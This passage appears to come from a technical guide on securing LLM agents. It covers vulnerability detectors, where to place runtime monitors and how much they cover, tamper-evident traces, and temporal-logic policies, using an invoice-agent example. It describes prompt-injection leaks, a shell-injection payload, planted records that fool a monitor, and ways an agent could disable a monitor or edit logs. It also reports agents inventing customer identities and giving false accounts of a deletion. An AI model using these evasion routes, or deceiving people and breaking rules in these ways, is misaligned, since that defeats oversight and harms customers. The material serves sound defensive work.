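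A confirmed flaw also gives a coding agent something concrete to repair. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which attacks newly written code and returns any successful attack to the agent that wrote it. One model writes short attack scripts but does not judge the outcome. A sandbox runs each script and records what the program did, and 21 fixed detectors check the record for signs of a violation. A model judges only the cases that remain unclear.

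A script can mislead by replacing the function it claims to attack, or by opening a secret file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON therefore requires evidence that the tested code caused the violation, and rejects any script that imitates one. These checks rejected 11% of the scripts in one set of experiments.

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with other kinds of feedback over five rounds of repair. One column shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs that passed hidden tests of both function and security. The other shows the change in the share that each kind of feedback classified as secure.

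| Feedback | Change in its own rating | Change on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL warnings | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

When a model was the judge, the code only looked safer. A team that lets a coding agent revise its work until a reviewing model approves should expect the same problem. FALCON's advantage was much smaller on whole repositories. On 186 Python tasks, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's patches that passed the security tests from 20% to 25%.

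### AgentLens

A vulnerable function in an agent may be harmless because the model has no way to call it or a permission check blocks the call. Lv and colleagues built AgentLens to find out whether an attacker can reach a vulnerability through the agent's normal operation.

AgentLens first parses the agent's code and settings and builds a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the model interface, and the edges record which component calls another or passes data to it. It then adds possible weaknesses and the agent's own guardrails to the nodes. The weaknesses come from public vulnerability databases and from Claude Code, which searches the code using ten sets of instructions based on the OWASP list for agents. The guardrails include input checks, permission rules and requests for human approval.

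Next, AgentLens searches the graph for paths from outside input to a critical operation, such as a shell command or a database query. In the invoice agent, one path would run from the billing mailbox through the model and `fetch_page` to the shell. Many paths overlap, so AgentLens drops any path contained in a longer one and keeps one from each group with the same start, end and weaknesses.

The last stage tests each path on the running agent in a test environment, with the agent's guardrails on. A model writes a plausible task that should lead the agent along the path. The task can have up to five turns because some operations become available only after earlier steps. AgentLens then uses conditions the researchers defined in advance to check whether a violation occurred, and security experts review the result.

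Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents. It derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, a ratio of 62.86%, and took about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers. The number of suspected weaknesses, or weak nodes, was a poor predictor of the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had 303 weak nodes and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, while Roo-Code had 31 and 10.

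One vulnerability in Aider resembles a problem in the invoice agent's page-fetching tool. Aider asks the user before fetching a web address, but it doesn't check where the address leads. A project's documentation file can therefore direct Aider to an internal address of the cloud service it runs on. A reviewer looking only for a guardrail would find the confirmation prompt and might conclude that the path was safe.

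The researchers also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz. AgentFuzz finds chains of function calls that end in a dangerous operation, then has a model write and vary prompts to trigger them. On Langflow, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz 3 and Agent Audit none. On Aider, AgentLens confirmed 8, Agent Audit 3 and AgentFuzz none. AgentFuzz found 171 call chains in Aider, but none of its 30 starting prompts reached the dangerous operation at the end of a chain. It uses only single prompts, so it can miss flaws that take several turns to trigger.

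The comparison favours AgentLens because it counts a wider range of problems. Several of its CVEs describe an agent that followed hostile instructions in a project file, such as a planted "coding standard" that called for insecure database queries. These are successful prompt injections, which a scanner that looks for unsafe functions could not be expected to report. They also depend on the model, so a team that changes models would have to test for them again.

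Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so Lv and colleagues estimated recall on 20 published flaws in OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15, with no false positives. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most 2 on its own, which suggests that the graph and the tests contribute far more than any memory of the published reports. Results were fairly stable across five repetitions on Aider, which confirmed 7 or 8 vulnerabilities each, but all five used the same graph, so they don't show how much the graph itself would vary. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and customer-service agents may behave differently.

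### The invoice agent's three code flaws

Once the team has labelled tool parameters as sources, CodeQL should report the shell command in `fetch_page`. A model can rank this warning safely, since filters rarely dismiss command injections. The sandbox test can then confirm the flaw, and the team should rerun it after the fix.

The team still needs a written rule and two test customers to test for the missing ownership check in `get_bills`. A model can list every tool that accepts a customer number, so that the team tests them all. When the tester logs in as the first customer and asks the chat for the second customer's bills, the agent's model may refuse. The flaw would still be there, and a differently worded request might succeed. The tester should therefore also call the tool directly, with the first customer's login and the second customer's number. If the tool returns the bills, it has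 no ownership check.

Agent Audit already has a rule for the MCP setting that exposes the whole disk, so detecting it doesn't require a language model. The team can confirm the finding by placing a marker file outside the template folder and requesting it from the filesystem server. The team should not let a model-based filter close this warning, because the model might well classify it as a recommendation.

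A failed confirmation does not prove that code is safe. The input may have been wrong, the agent may not have reached the necessary state, or the test environment may have lacked a service that the attack needs. When none of its scripts produces a valid test, FALCON records "no evidence" rather than "secure", and even a "secure" verdict means only that FALCON observed no violation. A team should keep unconfirmed findings open until somebody has read the code, and close them only with a stated reason.

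### Deciding whether to accept a detector

Before adopting a detector, a team should decide how many missed flaws and how many hours of review it can accept, then test the whole pipeline, including any filter, on its own code. The following procedure addresses the main weaknesses of the studies so far.

1. Hold out flaws by date. Use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended and after the team finished its rules. Old flaws from a private repository also work if the model has never had access to them. Switch off web access during the test.
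2. Include the fixed version of every flaw, together with the functions that call it. Report results separately for injection, authorization and settings, because a good average can hide a filter that dismisses most flaws of one type.
3. Measure precision on live code. Run the detector on the current repository, draw a random sample of its warnings and have two people judge them independently. In Xiong and Zhang's C and C++ sample, two experienced reviewers initially disagreed on 7 of 50 warnings, so a single reviewer's labels are not a firm standard. Check a sample of the dismissed warnings too.
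4. Count the review hours. At 25 minutes per warning, 50 warnings take one person about 21 hours. If only 12% are correct, as in the OpenClaw sample, each correct finding costs about three and a half hours.
5. Repeat every run that uses a model at least three times, with the same code and settings. Record which flaws each run found and which warnings it raised. If the team plans to combine several runs in production, it should measure precision on the combined warnings.

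## Deciding what to record and where to place the monitor

The team can fix the invoice agent's shell command, ownership check and MCP setting before release, but the fourth problem, the agent leaking a customer's record by email, can still happen. A monitor that receives the outgoing message but not the email that prompted it cannot distinguish a leak from ordinary customer service. The team therefore has to decide what to record before it chooses a rule or model to evaluate it.

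### The contents of a trace

A reviewer who wants to reconstruct a harmful run needs these events, in order and with their times:

- the text that entered the prompt, with the source of each piece
- each tool call, with its full arguments
- each result that a tool returned
- each permission decision, with the rule or the person behind it
- effects on files and the network
- the identity of any sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of the work) and of the agent that started it
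- the versions of the model, the standing instructions and the tools

The harness has to record where each part of the prompt came from as it builds the prompt, because this is hard to recover later. It also has to record the effects of tool calls separately, because a tool can fail or do more than the model requested, and the model's account of what happened may be wrong, as it was after the Replit deletion. Since MCP servers can change their tools mid-conversation, the harness should also store a new fingerprint of the tool definitions whenever they change.

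A trace of the fourth problem might look like this:

| Step | Event | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts | Customer 4471 is logged in; versions of model, instructions and tools |
| 2 | Prompt | Instructions from the company, question from customer 4471 |
| 3 | Tool call | `get_bills`, customer number 4471 |
| 4 | Permission decision | Allowed, number matches the login |
| 5 | Result | Three bills of customer 4471 |
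| 6 | Tool call | Search the billing mailbox for "4471" |
| 7 | Permission decision | Allowed, agent may search this mailbox |
| 8 | Result | Two mails, one from an unknown outside sender who wants a copy "for the auditors" |
| 9 | Tool call | Send a message to an outside address, bills attached |
| 10 | Permission decision | Allowed, agent may send mail |
| 11 | Network effect | Connection to the company's mail server, 48 kB sent |
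| 12 | Delivery | Mail server accepts the message for the outside address |

To recognise the leak, a monitor has to connect the owner of the bills (step 5), the stranger's request (step 8) and the recipient (step 9). If the trace omitted the sender in step 8, it would look the same as one in which the customer had her bills sent to her accountant. To prevent the leak, the monitor needs all of this before the harness carries out the call in step 9. Steps 11 and 12 come too late for prevention, but a reviewer can use them to confirm that the message was sent.

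### Four places for a monitor

A team can put a monitor in the harness, in a gateway (a proxy between the harness and its tool servers), in the model provider's service, or in the operating system's kernel, which starts programs and opens files and connections for them.

| Position | What the monitor can read | What it misses | Can it block? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Content of the tool calls it carries | The prompt, local tools, direct connections | Yes, before the tool server gets the call | Routing all tool traffic through it |
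| Harness | Prompt, tool calls, session, permission decisions | What a tool's code does once it runs | Yes, before the tool runs | Integration with each agent framework |
| Provider's service | Prompts and model outputs | Permission decisions, real effects | Yes, by withholding an output | Dependence on the provider's controls and logs |
| Kernel | Processes, files and connections on the machine | Purpose, content, effects on other machines | Yes, if it can enforce rules as well as observe | Installation on every machine, and a noisy record |

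If the invoice agent's database and mail tools run on remote MCP servers, a gateway can read both the customer number and the recipient's address. It does not receive the customer's original question unless the harness forwards it, and it receives nothing from `fetch_page`, which runs inside the agent's own program.

The harness is the best position for the fourth problem because it builds the prompt and runs the tools, so it handles every fact in steps 1 to 10. But a monitor there shares a machine, and often a process, with the agent, so a command that an attacker injects through `fetch_page` might switch the monitor off. Developers also have to find suitable places in each framework to record from, test the integration and maintain it as the framework changes, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry,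 which develops open standards for software monitoring, is testing whether agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code.

A model provider receives the whole prompt with each request, so it could inspect the planted mail and the model's request to send the bills. It can't tell whether the harness then sent them, because it learns only what the harness reports in the next prompt. Some providers also run the tools or route calls to them, so they can inspect more of the run. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives two Microsoft services as examples. Foundry applies checks when its agent service calls a tool and when the tool responds, and Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through its own gateway.

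Kernel monitors on Linux usually rely on eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. These monitors record almost everything the agent's processes do on the machine, whichever framework the agent uses. If somebody exploits `fetch_page`, the record shows the shell starting a second program. But for the leaked bills, it shows only a connection to the company's mail server, which every legitimate invoice also produces. The recipient's address is inside the message, which a system-call monitor doesn't read.

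Monitors placed where they can see more of what an action means tend to have less coverage, which is the share of an agent's routes to action that the monitor can observe. A gateway can compare a recipient with the customer's address, but it misses every action that doesn't pass through it. A kernel monitor records nearly every action on the machine, but mostly as file paths, program names and network addresses, mixed with events from unrelated programs.

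### Measuring coverage 

Toyoda and colleagues studied which actions a control checks in practice. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight placements for the control, counting no control as one. Three placements use a gateway, with increasingly strict rules about which traffic must pass through it. The other four are the harness's own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, a policy engine inside the harness process, and the kernel.

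An action counts as checked if it passes through a point where the control evaluates it, prevented if something other than the control, such as a network rule, blocks it, and bypassed otherwise. The control may still make the wrong decision about a checked action.

The researchers worked out the outcome for each path and placement by reasoning about the design. A gateway with no network restrictions checks one of the 15 paths, the harness's permission system checks five, and a monitor in the kernel checks 13. Five paths escape every placement except the kernel, so adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives a monitor more information but leaves those five open. Gateways were the largest group among the products the researchers classified.

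A team can use the derived outcomes as a checklist. For each family of paths, the team lists what its agent does and confirms that at least one control applies.

| Family of paths | What the team should list | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | Function tools, and tools that open files or connections themselves | Harness for the functions, kernel for files and connections |
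| Started processes | Programs that tools launch, including any that keep running | Harness or kernel at launch, kernel afterwards |
| Outgoing connections | Hosts the agent needs, and local programs that relay traffic | Network rule that blocks other hosts, kernel |
| Remote tool servers | Servers that the harness calls over HTTP | Gateway, harness or kernel |
| Local tool servers | Servers on the agent's own machine | Harness or kernel, or a gateway if calls pass through it |
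| Tools that call other tools | The inner calls | Kernel, or a gateway if the inner calls pass through it |
| Delegation | Sub-agents and the controls they inherit | Kernel, or any inherited control |
| Deferred work | Schedulers and services that accept jobs from the agent | Kernel, if it covers the program that runs the job |
| Actions without a tool call | Outputs the harness acts on directly, and other protocol messages | Kernel, or for some of them a gateway or network rule |

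Most of this table is untested because the test program covers only four of the 15 paths. It replays 15 fixed actions without running a model. Before each run, the program attempts a forbidden action and continues only if the control blocks it and logs the block. Afterwards, it compares the control's log with the record from Tracee, a separate kernel sensor.

Together, the harness's permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening connections, took effect unchecked. The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls.

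Toyoda and colleagues state that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes. This overstates the result for the kernel, because their table lists the kernel position as checking tool calls, and ActPlane had no hook that checked them. The 13 paths are therefore best read as those a kernel monitor could cover, and a team has to test whether the monitor it installs covers them. Installation can also be difficult, since ActPlane loaded on one version of the Linux kernel and failed on two others.

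The results support combining monitoring positions. Together, the harness's checks and ActPlane would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The remaining action was a kind of network message that ActPlane does not intercept, but a rule blocking outgoing connections stopped it in the gateway runs. But nobody ran all three together, and 15 actions are a small sample of what an agent can do.

### Joining model traffic to kernel events

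A kernel record becomes more useful if each event is linked to the model output that caused it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, attempt this without changing the agent's code. Their monitor attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so it can copy the model's prompts and responses as plain text. Other probes record processes, files and connections. The monitor then uses three signals to match a response to later events:

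- Process lineage: the event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- Timing: the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, address or command in the response also occurs in the event.

Suppose the model passes `fetch_page` an address followed by `; touch proof.txt`, and a fraction of a second later a descendant process of the agent runs `touch` on `proof.txt`. All three signals agree. AgentSight then gives the combined trace to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task.

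In one test, a planted instruction made a coding agent send out a password file. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated the run as a likely attack. The paper reports only case studies like this one, with no recall or false-positive rate. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average and 4.9% at most. Those figures don't include the fees for the second model.

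The matching fails when an effect comes much later or from an unrelated process. If the invoice agent edits a template today and another session uses it tomorrow, neither lineage nor timing links the two sessions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each interaction with the model. When the agent writes a file, the file keeps the label, and a process that later opens the file inherits the label. Sockets carry labels in the same way.

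This slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Labels can also spread too far and connect events that have little to do with each other. Bao and colleagues try to limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but they have not measured how often their labels are wrong or missing.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A team that changes its agent framework may have to rewrite its monitor if the two frameworks record data in different formats. OpenTelemetry defines a common format. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation in named fields, and its conventions for generative AI specify the field names.

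OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The standing instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the tool definitions are opt-in, so the trace could omit the planted mail if a team keeps the defaults. The version published before the agent conventions moved to a new repository also has no fields for permission decisions or for effects on files and the network, which means a team has to add its own.

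The names are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including conventions for MCP in 1.39. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. Their status was still "Development". Vendors are building on them anyway. Honeycomb, for example, uses version 1.40.0 for its agent traces (IDM, *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*).

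Version differences can also disable a monitor without an error message. Release 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but older recording libraries are supposed to keep their old format by default, so a rule that checks for the new name will not match their traces. Teams should pin the version they use and run a known trace through the monitor after every upgrade.

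### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a log on its own machine, and it might do so because an attacker told it to or because it is clearing disk space. The harness should immediately send each event to a separate server, using an account that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. If that server is unavailable, the harness can still let the agent answer simple questions, but it should hold back emails and other irreversible actions.

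The log server can make later changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint. For each event *eᵢ*, the server stores

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *H*(*eᵢ*))

where ‖ joins the two fingerprints. Changing an old event alters its fingerprint and every later value of *h*. Somebody who controls the server could recompute the whole chain, so the team should regularly copy the latest value to a system that neither the agent nor the log server can change.

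A hash chain does not help if the harness sends false events or omits some. To detect these problems, the team needs a second, independent record. In the guardscope tests, the control's log remains unverified until the kernel record supports it. The team can check email the same way, because the company's mail server keeps its own list of deliveries. A delivery from the agent's account with no matching tool call means the trace is incomplete, and a delivery that the monitor supposedly blocked means the block failed.

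### Personal data, retention and storage

The trace of the fourth problem contains a customer's bills and a stranger's mail, so these records can also leak from the log. OpenTelemetry warns that message fields are likely to contain personal data. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy decrypted traffic, which may include access keys, and both give traces to a second model. If an outside company runs that model, the company also receives the customer's data.

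Removing personal data from the trace can also remove evidence. If the recorder deletes every email address, a reviewer can't tell who received the bills. The monitor can instead examine the full content during the run and store a reduced version. For example, the recorder can replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always gets the same code, so a reviewer can still check whether the recipient matches the customer's account.

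Full prompts also take up a lot of space, because the harness sends the conversation so far with every model call. Suppose a run makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. Storing every prompt in full takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, while storing only the additions takes 100,000. At four bytes per token, 10,000 such runs a day would take about 200 GB if stored in full and 4 GB if only the additions were stored. A team that stores only the additions must also record when the harness shortens or drops part of the conversation, so that the prompts can be rebuilt.

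Web companies often save space by keeping only a random sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure speed but not to find rare harm, because a team that keeps one run in ten will lose the traces of about nine leaks in ten. It is better to keep a trace of every run and delete its contents sooner than the rest of the trace.

The invoice team might keep message contents for 30 days, accessible to only a few reviewers, and keep tool names, decisions, versions and coded addresses for a year. These periods are subject to any legal duty to keep logs. Because the hash chain uses a fingerprint of each event, the team can delete the contents and still verify the chain. Thirty days may be too short for an agent with long-term memory, because planted text can take effect much later. For such an agent, the team should keep the source of each memory entry for as long as the agent can read it.

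## Checking a running agent against written policies

The simplest monitor applies rules that people have written, as a code scanner does, but to the events of a run instead of lines of code. Researchers call this runtime verification. The monitor can be a small state machine, which keeps a state *q* that summarises the run so far. For each event *e*, it looks up a verdict *v* and a new state *q′*:

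(*q′*, *v*) = δ(*q*, *e*)

The verdict is allow, block or ask, where "ask" holds the action until a person decides.

### From one call to several

A monitor can check some rules using only the current call. To enforce "`fetch_page` may open only the payment provider's site", the monitor compares the host in the address with a list of allowed hosts, and the monitor's state never changes.

No rule of this kind solves the fourth problem, the bills leaked to a stranger, because a rule that blocked every message to an outside address would also stop the agent from sending invoices. The monitor has to remember that the agent has read a record. In plain words, the policy is "after reading a customer record, do not send to an outside address without approval". In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it becomes

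□ ∀*m* [(send_outside(*m*) ∧ ◆ read_record) → ◆ approved(*m*)]

Here □ means "at every step", ∀*m* means "for every message *m*", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". Each *m* is a message with its exact recipient and attachments, so approval of one message does not cover another. The same policy as a table of states is:

| Current state | Event | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record read | The database tool returns a record | Allow | Record read |
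| No record read | The agent requests a message to an outside address | Allow | No record read |
| Record read | The agent requests a message to an outside address | Ask | Waiting |
| Waiting | A person approves the message | Allow | Record read |
| Waiting | A person refuses, or nobody answers in time | Block | Record read |
| Any | Any other event | Allow | No change |

The trace of the fourth problem starts in the state "No record read". At step 5, the database tool returns three bills and the state changes to "Record read". The monitor allows the mailbox search in steps 6 to 8. At step 9, the agent requests a message to an outside address, so the monitor refers the request to a reviewer. A reviewer who sees the recipient, the bills and the mail "for the auditors" should refuse, which would prevent the delivery in steps 11 and 12.

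After a refusal, the machine returns to "Record read", so the agent can still finish the customer's request. A monitor could instead treat the blocked request as a permanent violation and reject everything that follows. Ferrando (2026) notes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that this is a legitimate way to shut down a run, but that the later rejections don't show that the later requests were unsafe.

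A customer's address is also outside the company, so the policy would require approval for every invoice. If each approval takes a minute, 500 invoices a day would take more than eight hours. The team can exempt the address on file for the logged-in customer, but then the monitor has to track where each address came from.

### AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL

Developers write AgentSpec rules, each of which consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. For example, a policy could limit `get_bills` to customer 4471 for one session. Developers can write Progent policies themselves or have a language model derive them from the user's request. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems as mainly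 examining the current call. However, some AgentSpec rules can use history, and developers can add their own code to remember earlier events.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks data instead of the order of calls. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model extracts facts from emails and web pages but can't call tools. The interpreter that runs the program labels every value with its source and its permitted readers, and copies those labels to anything computed from the value. Engineers write each tool's policy in terms of these labels.

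In the invoice agent, the bills would be labeled as readable only by the company and customer 4471, so the mail tool's policy would stop the message to the stranger. If the agent had read the bills but attached only a public price list, CaMeL could let the message through, whereas the state machine above would require confirmation. CaMeL largely fixes its program before any model reads the mail, so it is poorly suited to tasks where the right next step depends on what an email says.

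A language model can also write the rules before a run. In *interwhen* (2026), a model lists forbidden calls and safe orderings, and ordinary code enforces them. This saves work, but a policy can be syntactically valid without expressing the intended rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. Newer models may do better, and the result may not carry over to agent policies, but a team should still test every generated policy on traces for which it knows the right verdict.

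### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and their co-authors tested temporal policies on two public collections of agent runs. In AgentDojo, agents work on tasks such as banking and email while an attacker's instructions are hidden in the data they read. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which individually harmless steps lead to a harmful one. The researchers replayed the recorded calls through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal formulas, without running any agents. The results therefore show what the monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked.

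The researchers wrote five general policies, which require approval before the agent deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a setting or device. The policies flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). In AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 38%). STAC has no harmless runs from which to calculate a false-positive rate.

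A false-positive rate of 29.3% is far too high for automatic blocking. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, the policies would flag about 418 harmless runs for every attack they caught. The worst results were on the banking tasks, where the policies flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve moving money too.

Much of this imprecision arises because the user in an AgentDojo recording writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so each policy simply flags a type of action. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and found that the user had given permission before a change in 52.5% of them. An agent that asks users for confirmation would probably trigger fewer false alarms, but nobody has measured this because τ-bench contains no labelled attacks.

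Policies that remember earlier data were more precise. One flags a bank transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. A similar policy for email checks whether the recipient has appeared in a contact field. The table compares each with a policy that flags every action of that type taken without approval.

| Policy | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
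|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Any outgoing data | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

These samples of harmless runs are small, but the pattern held in the pooled runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The payee policy cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the general policy had flagged.

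An attacker can exploit this memory by planting a false record. The researchers added a single line, formatted like an account or directory entry, that named the attacker as a recipient. The monitor then treated the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged and 99% of the email runs. The researchers fixed this by accepting a name only from the result of a lookup that the agent had issued. After that, none of the tested lines worked, and the monitor caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms.

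This fix would not be enough for the invoice agent, which searches the billing mailbox itself and receives the stranger's mail as a genuine search result. Its monitor should accept addresses only from the customer database, and the team must also control who can change the addresses there.

The monitor also depends on correct event labels. An early version of the replay program treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval. That included "slack", so inviting somebody to a Slack workspace silenced every later warning in the run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. A team with only a few dozen tools should label each one by hand.

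### Combining two kinds of monitor

Temporal logic suits rules about the order of calls, but some checks, such as searching a report for passwords, are easier to write as ordinary code. Ferrando built a system that sends the same events to different monitors, gives each only the fields it needs, and combines their verdicts.

One test used two monitors to check an agent that responds to computer incidents. The first, a temporal monitor, allowed a repair only if somebody had approved it within the last six steps and the agent had saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also rejected reports marked as secret. The second, written in ordinary code, checked each outgoing report's destination and searched its text for a secret key. A script produced 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through. Together they stopped all six and allowed all 28 safe calls.

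The same person wrote the rules and the test calls, and no language model chose the actions. So these figures show that the two monitors work together, but they are weak evidence of how often the monitors would fail in production. Ferrando designed the system for any kind of monitor but tested only these two.

In a further experiment, Ferrando removed the incident number from the temporal monitor's events, and an approval for one incident then let the agent send a report about another. The invoice monitor could fail the same way if all customers shared one state, so it needs a separate state for each session.

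### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that monitors that can only observe a run and stop it cannot enforce rules of the form "this good thing eventually happens". They can enforce rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties.

A monitor that can only stop the agent can prevent a leak, but it can't ensure that every customer eventually gets an answer, because it can check only the events so far. A leak breaks the policy at a definite step, whatever happens afterwards, so the monitor can stop the run just before it. A customer who is still waiting might get an answer at the next step, and stopping the run would guarantee that she doesn't. A deadline would let the monitor detect that an answer is late, but stopping the agent still wouldn't produce one. A monitor that can also insert or replace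 actions can, for example, send the customer a standard reply and pass her request to an employee.

Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every violation of an enforceable policy if four conditions hold: all effects pass through the monitor, it checks actions one at a time, it rejects every action that would break the policy, and a rejection or a monitor crash stops the action. The first condition, complete coverage, is hard to achieve. Parallel tool calls can break the second. Suppose a policy allows three messages per session and the agent has sent two. If the harness checks two more at the same time, the monitor may count only two sent messages in each check and allow both, bringing the total to four.

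### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

A written policy describes actions, but it can't express in general whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose. For example, an attacker could plant an email telling the invoice agent to inform the customer that the company has a new bank account. The agent would satisfy every rule above, because it would be writing to the customer's own address about her own bill. The customer would then send her payment to the attacker.

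Kekatos and colleagues tested five general policies on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the unsafe records involve misinformation, bad advice or a breach of privacy. The policies flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

The team could add a rule that bank details may come only from a fixed template. That rule would stop the fraud above but not a false statement about a due date. Judging whether a message is true and helpful requires a person or a model.

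### The cost to useful work

Dantas and colleagues warn that blocking individual unsafe actions does not by itself lead agents to complete tasks safely. Their main evidence is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Before each action, the same model, prompted as a verifier, checked the proposed action against the written procedures and could send it back up to three times. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

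The agents had done no better without the verifier:

| Model and tasks | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

These figures show that checking actions did not make two weak agents competent. They don't support the claim in the survey's summary of the evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. Dantas and colleagues give that claim their lowest certainty rating, and no independent study has replicated the figures.

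Most of the tasks the agents completed involved a violation, often an invented identity. When one customer hesitated to give her details, the agent looked her up as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this. That run had no verifier, but in runs that had one, it often failed to stop violations. The harness let an action through after three rejections, which happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, far fewer than the number of tasks completed with a violation. The verifier must therefore have accepted most of those violations, and the 94% probably doesn't include them.

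Rejections alone seem to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% in runs with neither. These rates include unsafe completions, and the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. Adding the verifier and a separate planning step multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

Rules in ordinary code run much faster. In Ferrando's measurements, a tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds longer with a monitor that returned its verdict immediately. AgentSpec reports milliseconds per rule. But Dantas and colleagues compared the overhead of six enforcement systems and had a figure only for AgentSpec, and none of the studies in the review measured the effect on task completion time. For the invoice team, waiting for approvals would probably take far longer than running the rules.

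Enforcement can also preserve useful work or even improve it. Agent-C, another system in the review, steers the model's output during generation, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the task-utility score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, blocked forbidden actions in simulated missions such as medical evacuations. Four in five episodes with a refusal still reached a compliant outcome, although in a simulation the researchers decide which alternatives are available.

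### The case for deterministic rules

People who prefer deterministic rules can reply that the verifier in the τ-bench study was a prompted model, so its failures are weak evidence against rules written in code. Sah and colleagues themselves recommend programmatic checks, such as rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session, which would have stopped "John Doe". Such a rule gives the same result every time, even if an attacker argues for an exception, and developers can read and test it. A failed task may also do less harm than a leak, because the company can send a blocked invoice later but can't recall one that has leaked.

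This reply is convincing for identifiers, amounts and recipients if someone writes the right rule. The proposed check would not stop the leak in the fourth problem, because the stranger's address appears earlier in the session, in the mailbox search, so the rule also has to specify which sources count.

Rules also miss actions that nobody anticipated. The five general policies missed 136 STAC chains because the final action, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry, fit none of their categories. A team can avoid such gaps by blocking every call that no rule permits. This is practical for the invoice agent, which has few tools, but much harder for a coding agent that writes its own shell commands.

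## Using models to judge an agent's behaviour

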